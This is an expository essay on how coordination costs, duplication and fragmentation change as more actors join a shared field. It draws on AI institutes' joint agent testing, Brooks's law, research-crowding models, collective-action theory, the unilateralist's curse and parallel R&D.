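# Coordination costs and fragmentation as the number of actors in a shared field grows

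## Actors, coordination costs, duplication and fragmentation

Coordination costs are the time and money that people or organisations spend on fitting their work to that of others rather than on the work itself. Fragmentation is the division of a field's money, staff or authority among many separate bodies. Both become concerns when a problem attracts more participants, such as laboratories studying one disease, donors in one poor country, or governments writing rules for one technology. Each newcomer brings effort and perhaps a new idea, but the others have to keep it informed, and it may unknowingly repeat what somebody has already done. Research on the question comes from organisation theory, software engineering, the study of science and the economics of foreign aid, and uses a few terms that are easily confused.

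### Three institutes and one test

In 2025 nine members of an international network of government AI institutes jointly tested AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *International joint testing exercise*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how the British and Australian institutes and the European Union's AI Office handled the strand on hacking. They ran the same two models on the same two sets of hacking problems. They first used common settings: ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt, and one value for the randomness of the output. Each institute then varied different settings to see which affected the scores. Afterwards five institutes, including two of the original three, split the work of reading the transcripts.

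Each institute here is an *actor*, meaning a person, organisation, funder, government or AI agent that decides for itself what to do in the field. Together they make up a *shared field*, a set of actors whose work bears on the same goal and who have no common superior. For example, NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that the US institute would continue to advocate American interests in the network's discussions, and no other member can order it to stop.

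Settling the common settings took somebody's time, and that time is a *coordination cost*. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from a Washington think tank, put the minimum price of such collaboration at staff time, capacity and possibly money. It also expected savings, because institutes that share out research need not each do all of it. (CSIS was writing before the network's first meeting, so both the price and the savings were forecasts.)

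*Duplication* means two or more actors doing the same work when one would have been enough, while *replication* means repeating work to check it. They can look identical from outside, but a second run is replication only if its result could have changed someone's mind. The first round, in which the three institutes ran the same tests, looks like replication. Earlier joint exercises had found that small changes of method can shift results a lot, so the institutes ran the common baseline to make sure their set-ups matched. The network has since adopted replication as a more general principle. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement that evaluators should report their methods fully enough for others to replicate the results.

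It is less clear how much work is duplicated in building tests than in running them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of such benchmarks, found that the best-known ones cluster around the same familiar risks, while several risks that matter once a system is in use were left to newer or more specialised tests. This could mean that much of the work is duplicated, or that separate teams are measuring different aspects of the same risk. There is some evidence that the second explanation is partly right. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 40 benchmarks and found that they lead to materially conflicting judgements of safety, so they are not all copies of each other. But without a common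 standard, users cannot tell which test to believe, and this harm from failing to coordinate has to be weighed against the costs of coordination.

*Two-way coordination* is discussion and dispute between actors of equal standing. When the network met people from industry in San Diego in late 2025, they debated how flexible a template for test reports should be. By UK AISI's account they did not reach agreement, and nobody present could impose an answer. *One-way coordination* is supervision, or rules, from an actor with authority over the others. The EU AI Office has roughly this kind of authority over companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) found that it was then the only institute of its type whose work was explicitly tied to a regulatory process.

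A *hub* is a body through which the other actors coordinate instead of dealing with each other directly. Britain, the network's coordinator for 2026, comes close to being one. A *module* is a group of actors who deal mostly with one another. The 2025 exercise had a second strand, led by Singapore, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, but the two strands were modules only in a loose sense, since at least four of the nine institutes worked in both. A *regime complex* is a set of overlapping international institutions on one issue, none of which has authority over the others. The network overlaps with other international bodies, and CSIS listed the G7, the United Nations, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the International Organization for Standardization among those that draw on the same small pool of expert officials.

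### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence

How much these actors need to talk to each other depends on their *interdependence*, the degree to which one actor's result depends on what another does. The standard classification comes from the sociologist James Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967), and the testing exercise contains an example of each kind of interdependence.

Interdependence is pooled when each actor works alone and the results are added together. In the Singapore-led strand, institutes translated the test tasks into their own languages and marked the models' answers. A poor Korean translation would have weakened the combined results, but it would not have delayed the French team. Interdependence is sequential when one actor's output is another's input. The institutes reading the hacking transcripts could not start until somebody had run the tests. Interdependence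 is reciprocal when each actor must adjust to the others, as with the common settings. If the Australians had wanted a higher token cap, the British and the AI Office would have had to rerun their baseline or give up the comparison, and either might have responded with a different proposal.

Each kind of dependence calls for its own means of control. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) sets out the claims in Thompson's book, in which three such means recur: rules for pooled work, schedules for sequential work, and mutual adjustment, which only reciprocal work needs. In mutual adjustment, the parties keep telling each other what they are doing and change course in response. Thompson's central proposition on structure is that organisations group positions to keep coordination costs down. They first put reciprocally dependent people together in small local groups with some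 autonomy, then group people whose work follows in sequence, and leave the rest to common rules. When reciprocal dependence extends beyond a group, they set up a task force, but a committee is enough when the dependence is sequential.

How much twenty institutes need to coordinate depends on how their work is connected. If their work is pooled, each has to follow one written standard, and none has to contact another. The network, now called NAAIMES and with ten members, produced such a standard in July 2026, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the standard aims to make separate evaluations comparable. If the twenty institutes work in sequence, there are nineteen handovers, and each institute deals with at most two neighbours. If any institute's choice may disrupt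 any other's, all 190 pairs have a reason to talk.

Thompson's scheme is harder to apply outside the firm. He was describing organisations, where a manager can put people who depend on each other in one group. No one has that power in a shared field, so actors form such groups only if they agree to. The scheme also only ranks its three kinds of interdependence, so it can't be used to tell whether three pooled links require more or less coordination than one reciprocal link.

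### The number of possible pairs

The figure of 190 comes from a simple count. Each of *n* actors can pair with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, once from each end, so the number of distinct pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Five actors can form 10 pairs, twenty can form 190, and a hundred can form 4,950. Each newcomer adds as many possible links as there are actors already in the field. Brooks's law, the software engineering rule that adding people to a late project makes it later, rests partly on this arithmetic.

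The formula gives the maximum number of links, not a measured cost. Many pairs never have any reason to speak, and a link may take up one e-mail a year or half of somebody's job. *Combinatorial Explosion of Communication Channels*, a short course note, explains that links grow roughly with the square of the number of actors and lists the usual remedies, which are to split the project into subprojects, let people specialise, and have managers handle most of the contact between groups. Dividing twenty actors into four modules of five, each with one spokesperson, would reduce the possible links from 190 to 46, with 40 inside the modules and 6 among the spokespeople. A separate hub would need only 20 links, one for each actor, but somebody has to fund it, and messages that pass through it can arrive late or garbled.

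Communication is also only part of the burden. In *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, a theoretical paper mainly about animal groups, Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025) say that communication costs can grow rapidly with group size, a weaker claim than that they grow with its square. They add that members must time their actions, combine partial results and cope with limits on how much information they can exchange. Members may also want different things. Pigeons that have learnt different routes home average their headings when the headings differ a little, but follow a leader or split up when they differ a lot. Counting pairs ignores such disagreements because it treats every link as equally easy.

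### The chance that at least one actor does something

A second formula governs the benefits of numbers, and some of the dangers. Suppose that each of *n* actors has the same chance *p* of doing a particular thing, and that what one does has no bearing on what the others do. Each fails to do it with probability 1 − *p*. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. So the chance that at least one does it is

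1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Actors | Possible pairs | Chance that at least one acts, at 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 23% |
| 20 | 190 | 64% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99% |

Duplicate testing may be useful. In the hacking tests, faults in the simulated computers turned up in 13 to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, and such faults can make a model look less capable than it is. If ten institutes each had a 5% chance of noticing a given fault, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would notice it.

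A harmful step is more likely to be taken when any one of many well-meaning actors can take it alone, a tendency called the *unilateralist's curse*. If ten institutes each hold a set of test questions that would help an attacker, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the set safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%. One error is enough, because the nine institutes that judged correctly cannot undo the publication. Institutes do hold views on what to withhold. UK AISI reports, for example, that the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive material on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

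The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that *p* stays constant as *n* rises, but both assumptions can fail. If ten institutes follow the same guidance and use the same software, they are likely to overlook the same faults, and in the extreme case ten have no better chance than one. Common standards make results easier to compare but may also make the attempts less independent. A constant *p* is reasonable if newcomers bring their own money. But if a field splits one actor's budget into twenty parts, each with a twentieth of the original 5% chance, the chance of at least one success is just under 5%, no better than before the split.

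### Measuring fragmentation

Counting actors is a poor measure of fragmentation, because it gives a funder with a few thousand dollars the same weight as one with a few hundred million. Economists who study aid use shares. *Aid Fragmentation and Proliferation in Pakistan* takes its measure from Knack and Rahman, for whom an aid system is fragmented when it has many donors, each with a small part of the total. The *fragmentation index* is one minus the sum of the squared shares:

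*F* = 1 − Σ*s*².

*F* is the chance that two dollars picked at random from all the money in the field came from different funders. If the field has only one funder, *F* is 0.

Ten equal funders have a share of 0.1 each. The squares of their shares add up to 0.10, so the index is 0.90. If there are nine funders, and one holds 60% while the other eight hold 5% each, the large share contributes 0.36 to the sum and the eight small ones contribute 0.02, so the index is 0.62. The second field has only one fewer funder, but it is less fragmented than a field with three equal funders, which would score 0.67.

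The index barely changes when small funders multiply. If each of those eight small funders were split in half, making seventeen funders in all, the index would rise only from 0.62 to 0.63, while the number of possible pairs would rise from 36 to 136. The second change matters more to a charity that has to write a separate report to every funder. GlobalDev, a development research blog, makes a similar point about aid: indices built on squared shares are relevant if small donors follow the large ones and cause little extra work, but may mislead otherwise. When it mapped recipient countries on four different indicators, the results differed noticeably. A claim that a field is "too fragmented" is therefore hard to assess without knowing whether it refers to the number of actors or to their shares.

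### Where opinions divide

Some people think a field does better with fewer or larger actors, because each additional actor increases coordination costs and duplication faster than it adds useful work. Others want many independent actors. They argue that nobody knows beforehand which approach will succeed, and that separate attempts find more answers and catch more mistakes. A third group thinks the way actors are organized matters more than their number. In their view, the same twenty actors might spend most of their week in meetings or hardly any of it, depending on how interdependent their tasks are and whether modules, hubs or common standards let them avoid coordinating pair by pair.

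Much of the disagreement is about facts. It is unsettled how fast coordination costs rise as actors join, compared with the ceiling of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairwise links, and whether formally independent actors try different things. It is also unsettled how much parallel work is duplication, and how much is replication or a separate attempt that might have succeeded where the others failed. If the arrangement of actors matters most, another open question is who sets up and pays for a hub in a field where nobody has the authority to order one.

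## The case for fewer or larger actors

Adding actors can harm a shared field in at least four ways. Newcomers may slow down the people already at work. Research may yield less per person as more people do it. Members of a large group may leave the effort to one another. And the more actors decide independently, the more likely one of them is to make a mistake everyone has to live with. Slower work and lower yields depend mostly on the number of people, whoever employs them, but free riding and the risk of such a mistake depend on the number of independent decision-makers. Merging organisations might therefore reduce those two problems without anyone leaving the field.

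### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM computers, and later wrote *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the source of Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. According to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, part of his explanation is that newcomers must learn about the existing work before they become productive, and the people who teach them are usually taken away from finishing the job. Communication accounts for the rest of his explanation. *Brooks's Law* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, describes the gain from dividing work among *N* programmers as proportional to *N*, and the effort of coordinating and merging their work as proportional to *N*².

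The mathematician John D. Cook explains on his blog a formula for this trade-off, which he took from a conference talk by Kevlin Henney:

*t* = *W*[1 − *p*(*n* − 1)/*n* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2]

Here *t* is the calendar time to completion, *W* is the time one person would need alone, *n* is the number of people, and *p* is the share of the work that can be done in parallel. The first two terms in the bracket add up to (1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*, so adding people shortens only the parallel part. The last term adds time for every possible pair of people, where *k* is the time per pair as a fraction of *W*.

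Suppose 90% of the work can be done in parallel (*p* = 0.9) and each pair of actors adds coordination work equal to a thousandth of the whole job (*k* = 0.001).

| People | Time for the work | Time for communication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000*W* | 0 | 1.000*W* |
| 5 | 0.280*W* | 0.010*W* | 0.290*W* |
| 10 | 0.190*W* | 0.045*W* | 0.235*W* |
| 20 | 0.145*W* | 0.190*W* | 0.335*W* |
| 43 | 0.121*W* | 0.903*W* | 1.024*W* |

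A team of ten finishes fastest. Ten more people would save 0.045*W* of working time but add 0.145*W* of communication time, and a team of forty-three takes longer than one person working alone. The best team size is roughly the cube root of *p*/*k*, so cutting *k*, the communication time per pair, to an eighth would only raise the best size from ten to about nineteen.

But these results assume that everyone must talk to everyone else. Twenty people split into four modules of five need only 46 links, and the formula then gives a time of 0.191*W*, which is faster than ten people who all talk to each other. If each person has a single link to a hub, the best size is thirty, and forty-three people finish in about 0.164*W*, not counting any time the hub itself adds. Cook similarly objects that the communication paths in a real project form neither the simple tree of an organisation chart nor a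 complete set of pairs.

Cook doubts that communication is the main cost. If it were, he argues, better communication would ease the problem, and he thinks it hardly does. He blames Parkinson's law, in the sense that people make work for each other. Staff need a manager, then an accounts department, then a building with a guard. He may well be right, but his explanation is a problem for anyone who favours larger actors, because it applies to one organisation of four hundred people at least as much as to forty organisations of ten.

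Brooks called the law an "outrageous oversimplification". It also describes late projects, where everyone is working towards one product with a deadline. A new laboratory that picks its own question doesn't need training from the existing ones, and may not delay anyone. So the formula is most useful as a warning about tightly connected work, and only measurements can show how fast the coordination burden grows elsewhere.

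### Crowding in research

Researchers can get in each other's way without ever speaking. Two teams may chase the same result, and the one that comes second has added little. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect, and the usual way of expressing it comes from the growth theory of Charles Jones. Earlier models implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries did not fit this, and proposed a modified model that did. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write his equation as

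(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^(−*β*) *I*^*λ*

*A* is the level of technology, so the left-hand side is the rate at which technology improves. *I* is the input to research, such as the number of researchers, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *β* describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The other exponent, *λ*, describes the effect of crowding. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if *λ* is 1, but adds nothing if *λ* is 0.

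For values of *λ* in between, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^*λ*. With *λ* = 0.75 that is 1.68, so each researcher contributes 16% less on average than before. With *λ* = 0.5 it is 1.41, and with *λ* = 0.2 it is only 1.15, so the added researchers speed up progress by 15%.

Estimates cover nearly all of that range. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research input by labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 and cites earlier evidence for a value above 0.5. A hundredfold increase in research effort speeds up progress about thirtyfold at 0.75, but only two and a half times at 0.2.

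Each of these numbers is uncertain, partly because it is often unclear what to count as input, as Erdil and colleagues point out. Progress in computer chess could depend on the few people who write the leading programs or on everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the first group can grow much faster than the second. They add that in many practical cases, no measure of input predicts progress significantly better than assuming that *λ* is zero. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also cites an argument by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) that about half of the apparent crowding reflects a fall in researchers' average ability, because the most able people tend to go into research first.

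Even if crowding is strong, it isn't obvious that the field should have fewer organisations, because *I* counts researchers, not their employers. A hundred researchers in one institute are the same input as a hundred spread over twenty. Merging the institutes would reduce only the crowding that comes from teams unknowingly choosing the same topic, which a common manager could prevent.

*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) describes a cause of diminishing returns that no manager could remove. In its model, researchers either advance knowledge or absorb what others have found, and the faster the front of the field moves, the more often they have to stop and catch up. Each added researcher therefore speeds up progress by less than the last, even if nobody repeats anyone's work. At any time only about √*N* of the *N* researchers are at the front, which is about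 ten people in a community of 100 and about a hundred in one of 10,000.

Research can also have diminishing returns without there being too much of it. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Jones and Williams (2000) modeled the whole economy, including both congestion and the benefits of research to people who did not pay for it. They found that the economy typically invests too little in research, and that overinvestment required both extremely strong congestion and a very high real interest rate. An exponent of 0.2 might count as extreme congestion, but the interest rate would still have to be very high.

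### Free riding in large groups

Some work, such as maintaining a common database or running a hub, benefits a whole field but is no one's responsibility. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups are bad at doing such work: "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests".

Suppose a database costs 100 to build and is worth 1,000 to the field. If five laboratories share the benefit equally, each gains 200, so any one of them would pay for it alone. If fifty share it, each gains only 20, so none would pay for it alone, and each is tempted to let the other forty-nine pay.

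Olson's argument supports having one large actor at least as well as it supports having few actors. If benefits are proportional to size, an actor that makes up 60% of the field gains 600 from the database and will build it, however many small actors there are. A large actor is therefore one possible source of money for a hub when nobody can order that one be built.

The example assumes that the total value stays at 1,000 as laboratories join, which is strange for a database, since one laboratory's use of it takes nothing from another's. If the database is worth 200 to each laboratory regardless of how many others use it, a field of fifty contains fifty laboratories that would each gain by paying for it alone (though each may still wait for another to pay first). Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *Paradox of group size*, centered their review of the dispute on this feature of collective goods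 and concluded that close technical analysis does not support Olson's claim about size.

By 2001 the usual view was that Olson's claim that larger groups are less effective held for benefits that members divide among themselves, but not for benefits that all of them enjoy in full. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, argued that larger groups can be more effective even when members divide the prize. In their model, several groups compete, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Members choose their own effort by weighing the benefit to themselves against the cost.

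In the model, whether a larger group is more likely to win depends on how quickly the cost of one more unit of effort rises. Olson's reasoning fits a constant cost, as when a lobbyist can borrow any amount at the same interest rate. The cost of volunteering time rises, because the tenth hour in a week is harder to spare than the first. If this marginal cost rises with the square of effort and the group is one of many, quadrupling its membership cuts each member's share of the prize to a quarter, and each member responds by halving their effort. The group's total effort still doubles, so it is more likely to win. Esteban and Ray prove that the larger group has this advantage whenever the marginal cost rises more than in proportion to effort. If it rises more slowly, the larger group still has the advantage provided that enough of the prize is a benefit all members enjoy in full.

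In Esteban and Ray's model, a larger group wins more often, but each member has a lower expected payoff when the prize is fully divisible. That could discourage people from joining. The model also assumes a contest between groups, while many shared fields have no rival group to beat.

Empirical evidence counts against a simple rule about group size. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports laboratory experiments with groups of up to 100 people, in which large groups provided a public good as well as small ones did, even though one person's contribution made almost no difference. *Group Size and Collective Action* reports that among 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that guard their community forests, medium-sized villages did much better at monitoring than small or large ones. If that pattern is general, a field can have either too few or too many actors to provide common services,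 and Olson's argument doesn't show where the turning point is.

### When any one actor can go ahead

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many others could have done so but had not. His rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the story to illustrate what they named the unilateralist's curse.

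Each actor in the model carefully estimates the step's value to everyone, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The step is harmful, and *p* is the chance that an actor's error makes it look beneficial. If *p* is 0.01, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. With fifty actors, it is 39.5%.

An error rate of 1% is fairly optimistic. If errors follow the normal distribution, the rate is that low only when a step's harm is more than twice the standard deviation of the errors. When the harm is only one standard deviation, each actor has a 16% chance of misjudging it, and with four actors the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

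When any actor can take an action alone, the one with the highest estimate of its value decides whether it happens. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the highest estimate gets further from the truth as the group grows. Large groups are often wiser than small ones because individual errors cancel out in the average, but here the average doesn't determine the outcome.

They propose a "principle of conformity", by which actors who find themselves in this position become less willing to act alone, and they describe three ways of following it:

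- The actors can share their information and reasoning. This is costly, some of them may not know who the others are, and with dangerous information the sharing may be the very step in dispute.
- Each actor can allow for the curse privately. An actor whose decision makes the difference must be the most optimistic of the group, and should discount its estimate accordingly. In one worked case, two actors should each go ahead only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and four actors only if it exceeds 1.
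- The actors can keep their own opinions but defer in what they do, for instance to the law, to a majority vote, or to their best guess of how a vote would go. The slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought".

In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA until they had discussed the risks together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

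These remedies weaken the case for fewer actors because they work without removing anybody. Suppose five actors each have a 16% chance of misjudging a harmful step as safe. If each decides alone, the chance that at least one takes the step is about 58%. If they all accept the result of a majority vote, it falls to about 3%. But the actors have to find each other, talk and comply with the result, which five might manage easily but which gets harder as the number of actors grows.

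Bostrom and colleagues also consider a rule under which the tallest actor decides for everyone. They don't recommend it, but it reduces the losses almost as much as the sophisticated private adjustment does. This is probably the paper's best argument for concentration. The tallest actor has no better judgement than the rest, but the field still does better because it risks a mistake once instead of five times.

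Reading this as advice to merge has two problems. A single decider's bias goes uncorrected, as the paper notes about letting the tallest actor decide. And individuals in a merged organisation can still act alone, since anyone who can copy a file can publish it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, on the hopelessness of the American military position in Vietnam, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong.

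Ellsberg's case also illustrates a broader objection, that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted them down. Bostrom and colleagues take this seriously, but reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They also suggest that people in the past were so deferential for other reasons that a push towards acting alone did some good, and that science may no longer have this bias towards deference. That is plausible, but they offer no count of good and bad unilateral acts, and without one it is hard to say how cautious a given field should be.

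### When every actor must agree

Adding actors also makes a beneficial step less likely when it needs everyone's consent. If each actor independently agrees with probability 0.99, the step passes 95.1% of the time with five actors but only 60.5% of the time with fifty. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a reversed form of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one actor can block a good step rather than take a harmful one. In their example from Norse mythology, the ruler of the underworld will release the god Baldr only if everything in the world weeps for him, and he is not released because one giantess refuses.

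Requiring everyone's consent is a poor way to prevent rash action, because any one actor can then block a worthwhile action. A majority rule avoids both problems as long as most actors judge correctly, but owners of separate rights are rarely bound by a majority vote.

Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg applied this worry to medicine in *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* (1998). As universities and companies patented more of the early results of biomedical research, a firm developing a treatment might need permission from many separate owners, any of whom could refuse or ask too much. They called the outcome an anticommons, meaning a resource that people use too little because too many of them can exclude the others. (In the better-known tragedy of the commons, people overuse a resource because nobody can exclude anyone.)

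The evidence has mostly gone against this argument. *Whither the Research Anticommons?*, a review written about fifteen years later, examined changes in patent law and public research funding, as well as surveys of researchers. It concluded that the expected anticommons had not appeared to any significant extent, though it recommended keeping watch. One likely reason is that a patent owner who blocks a product earns nothing from it, and so has a motive to settle. The calculation with fifty actors leaves out such bargaining and gives each actor a fixed chance of refusing.

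Conflicting interests can also matter more than the number of actors. Only five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have a veto, yet their vetoes have repeatedly blocked resolutions, including some on Syria and Israeli settlements. If a measure needs unanimous support and each actor decides independently, five actors who each agree 90% of the time will pass it 59% of the time, slightly less often than fifty actors who each agree 99% of the time.

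### Teams racing to build AI

Another reason to prefer fewer actors is that rivals may cut corners to be first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016) for teams trying to build the first powerful AI. They assume that the first such system will be transformative and that precautions slow a team down.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. When *μ* is high, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success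 is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own safety level.

The effect of adding teams depends on what they know about each other. Here are the probabilities of disaster that the formulas give for an enmity of 0.5:

| What each team knows | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 5, two teams | *μ* = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
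| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When skill counts for little, more teams make a disaster more likely, regardless of what they know about capabilities. When skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own capability, more teams make a disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. If everyone's capability is public, how safely the leader acts depends on its lead over the second team, which tends to shrink as teams join.

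Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, while splitting them up would help only in very specific situations. They also find that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. This weakens the case for actors in a shared field keeping each other informed, at least about who is ahead.

The model leaves out a lot, so its exact percentages mean little. In it, all teams feel the same enmity towards each other, they choose their safety level once, and a second team can never catch a mistake made by the first. Merging teams in the model only reduces *n* and doesn't produce a more capable team.

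Reducing enmity between teams may be an alternative to merging them. When teams know nobody's capability, the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Enmity (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*) appear only as a product, so halving the enmity among ten teams reduces the danger as much as halving their number. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies and agreeing on common aims, all of which a field could try without losing any teams.

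## The case for many independent actors

When nobody knows which approach to a problem will work, trying several at once can be better than putting all resources into the most promising one. Twenty attempts with a 5% chance each have a 64% chance of at least one success if they are independent, but only 5% if they all succeed or fail together. The case for many actors therefore depends on their attempts being different, and on there being a reason why separate actors would try different things when one large actor would not.

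### Parallel attempts

The economist Richard Nelson worked on this problem at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through an example from his 1961 article. The Air Force wants a new fighter and can't tell which of several designs is best. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and tests then show whether the design is good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then complete a good one if there is one.

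| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because it cuts the chance of being left with a poor design from 60% to 36%. A third is worth building only if delay is expensive. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

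Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the Air Force builds one prototype, drops it if it is poor, and starts again up to twice, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. If each month is valued at $1 million, this is a little better than building a single prototype and worse than building two or three at once. Combining sequential and parallel attempts can help when each project is unlikely to succeed. In an example from Scherer's earlier work, each project has a 5% chance of success and the sponsor wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest plan runs six projects in the first period and, as long as none succeeds, 7, 8, 10, 12 and finally 17 in the following periods. The total is 60 projects, but an early success makes the later ones unnecessary.

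Parallel work doesn't suit every field. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends it most clearly where the advance sought is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. A field where every attempt needs its own particle accelerator would not meet the last condition.

Pursuing several approaches at once does not require separate actors. One air force pays for all of Nelson's prototypes, and the best-known parallel programme also had a single sponsor. Scherer recounts that the American defence authorities began with five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb, at an estimated $100 million each, and took four into production. The methods' apparent ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so choosing one early would have been risky. A large actor that pursues several options can evidently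 get much of the benefit that supporters of many actors want.

A single sponsor may not keep alternative approaches open. In November 1942, the authorities cancelled a plant for separating uranium by centrifuge because the method had proved intractable. Centrifuges later became the preferred method of poorer countries. Cancelling the plant may well have been right in wartime, but the example shows why it is useful to have a second actor with its own money, which can pursue an approach the first has rejected.

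### Credit and the division of labour

Separate actors can also all choose the same approach. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that the photographs are more likely to work. If each chemist picks the more promising method, nobody builds models, and the community fails if the photographs don't reveal the structure.

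In Kitcher's simplest model, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it is

*p*(1 − *e*^(−*kn*))

where *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people bring it towards that limit. The two methods cannot both succeed. With *N* researchers in all, the chance that somebody finds the answer is highest when the number on the better method is

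*n* = *N*/2 + ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)/(2*k*)

For instance, suppose there are 100 chemists, with *p*₁ = 0.6 for the photographs, *p*₂ = 0.3 for the models, and *k* = 0.1. If they all use photographs, the chance of success is 60%. The best split, 53 on photographs and 47 on models, raises it to 89.4%. This split is nearly even because a fifty-fourth person on photographs would add almost nothing.

Kitcher then asks what happens if the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. A crowded method becomes unattractive because its users have to split the chance of winning, so chemists move to the less likely method until nobody gains by switching. With the same numbers, they settle at 68 and 32 without anyone planning it, which gives an 88.7% chance of success, within a percentage point of the best arrangement.

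This fails when a method needs a critical mass of people. Suppose each method needs 30 people to reach its full potential, and the first few accomplish very little. If all 100 chemists work on photographs, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. In Kitcher's formula for such cases, a chemist who leaves alone to build models has only about a 0.1% chance, so nobody leaves. If eight leave together, each has a 0.66% chance, so they benefit from switching. Kitcher therefore proposes a laboratory whose director can move the whole staff to the other method. He also finds that if the entire workforce is too small to bring even one method to its full potential, everyone should work on the better method.

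These results favour several actors of moderate size over many very small ones. They also assume that researchers know roughly how likely each method is to succeed and how many people already use it. Kitcher defends this assumption as an idealisation of the rough judgements scientists make, such as that too many people are working on something.

Science gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and little or nothing to anyone close behind. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explains this rule as a way of allocating effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. In his account, the rule is especially well suited to cases where a second success adds little to the first.

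The priority rule, which rewards only the first success, discourages people from doing work that would only come second. Suppose a leading programme has a 60% chance of success and a rival has an independent 30% chance. The rival is needed only if the leader fails, so it raises the chance of at least one success by 12 percentage points. If society paid a full prize for every success, the rival could expect 30% of a prize, far more than it contributes. Under the priority rule, if each programme is equally likely to be first when both succeed, the rival can expect 21%.

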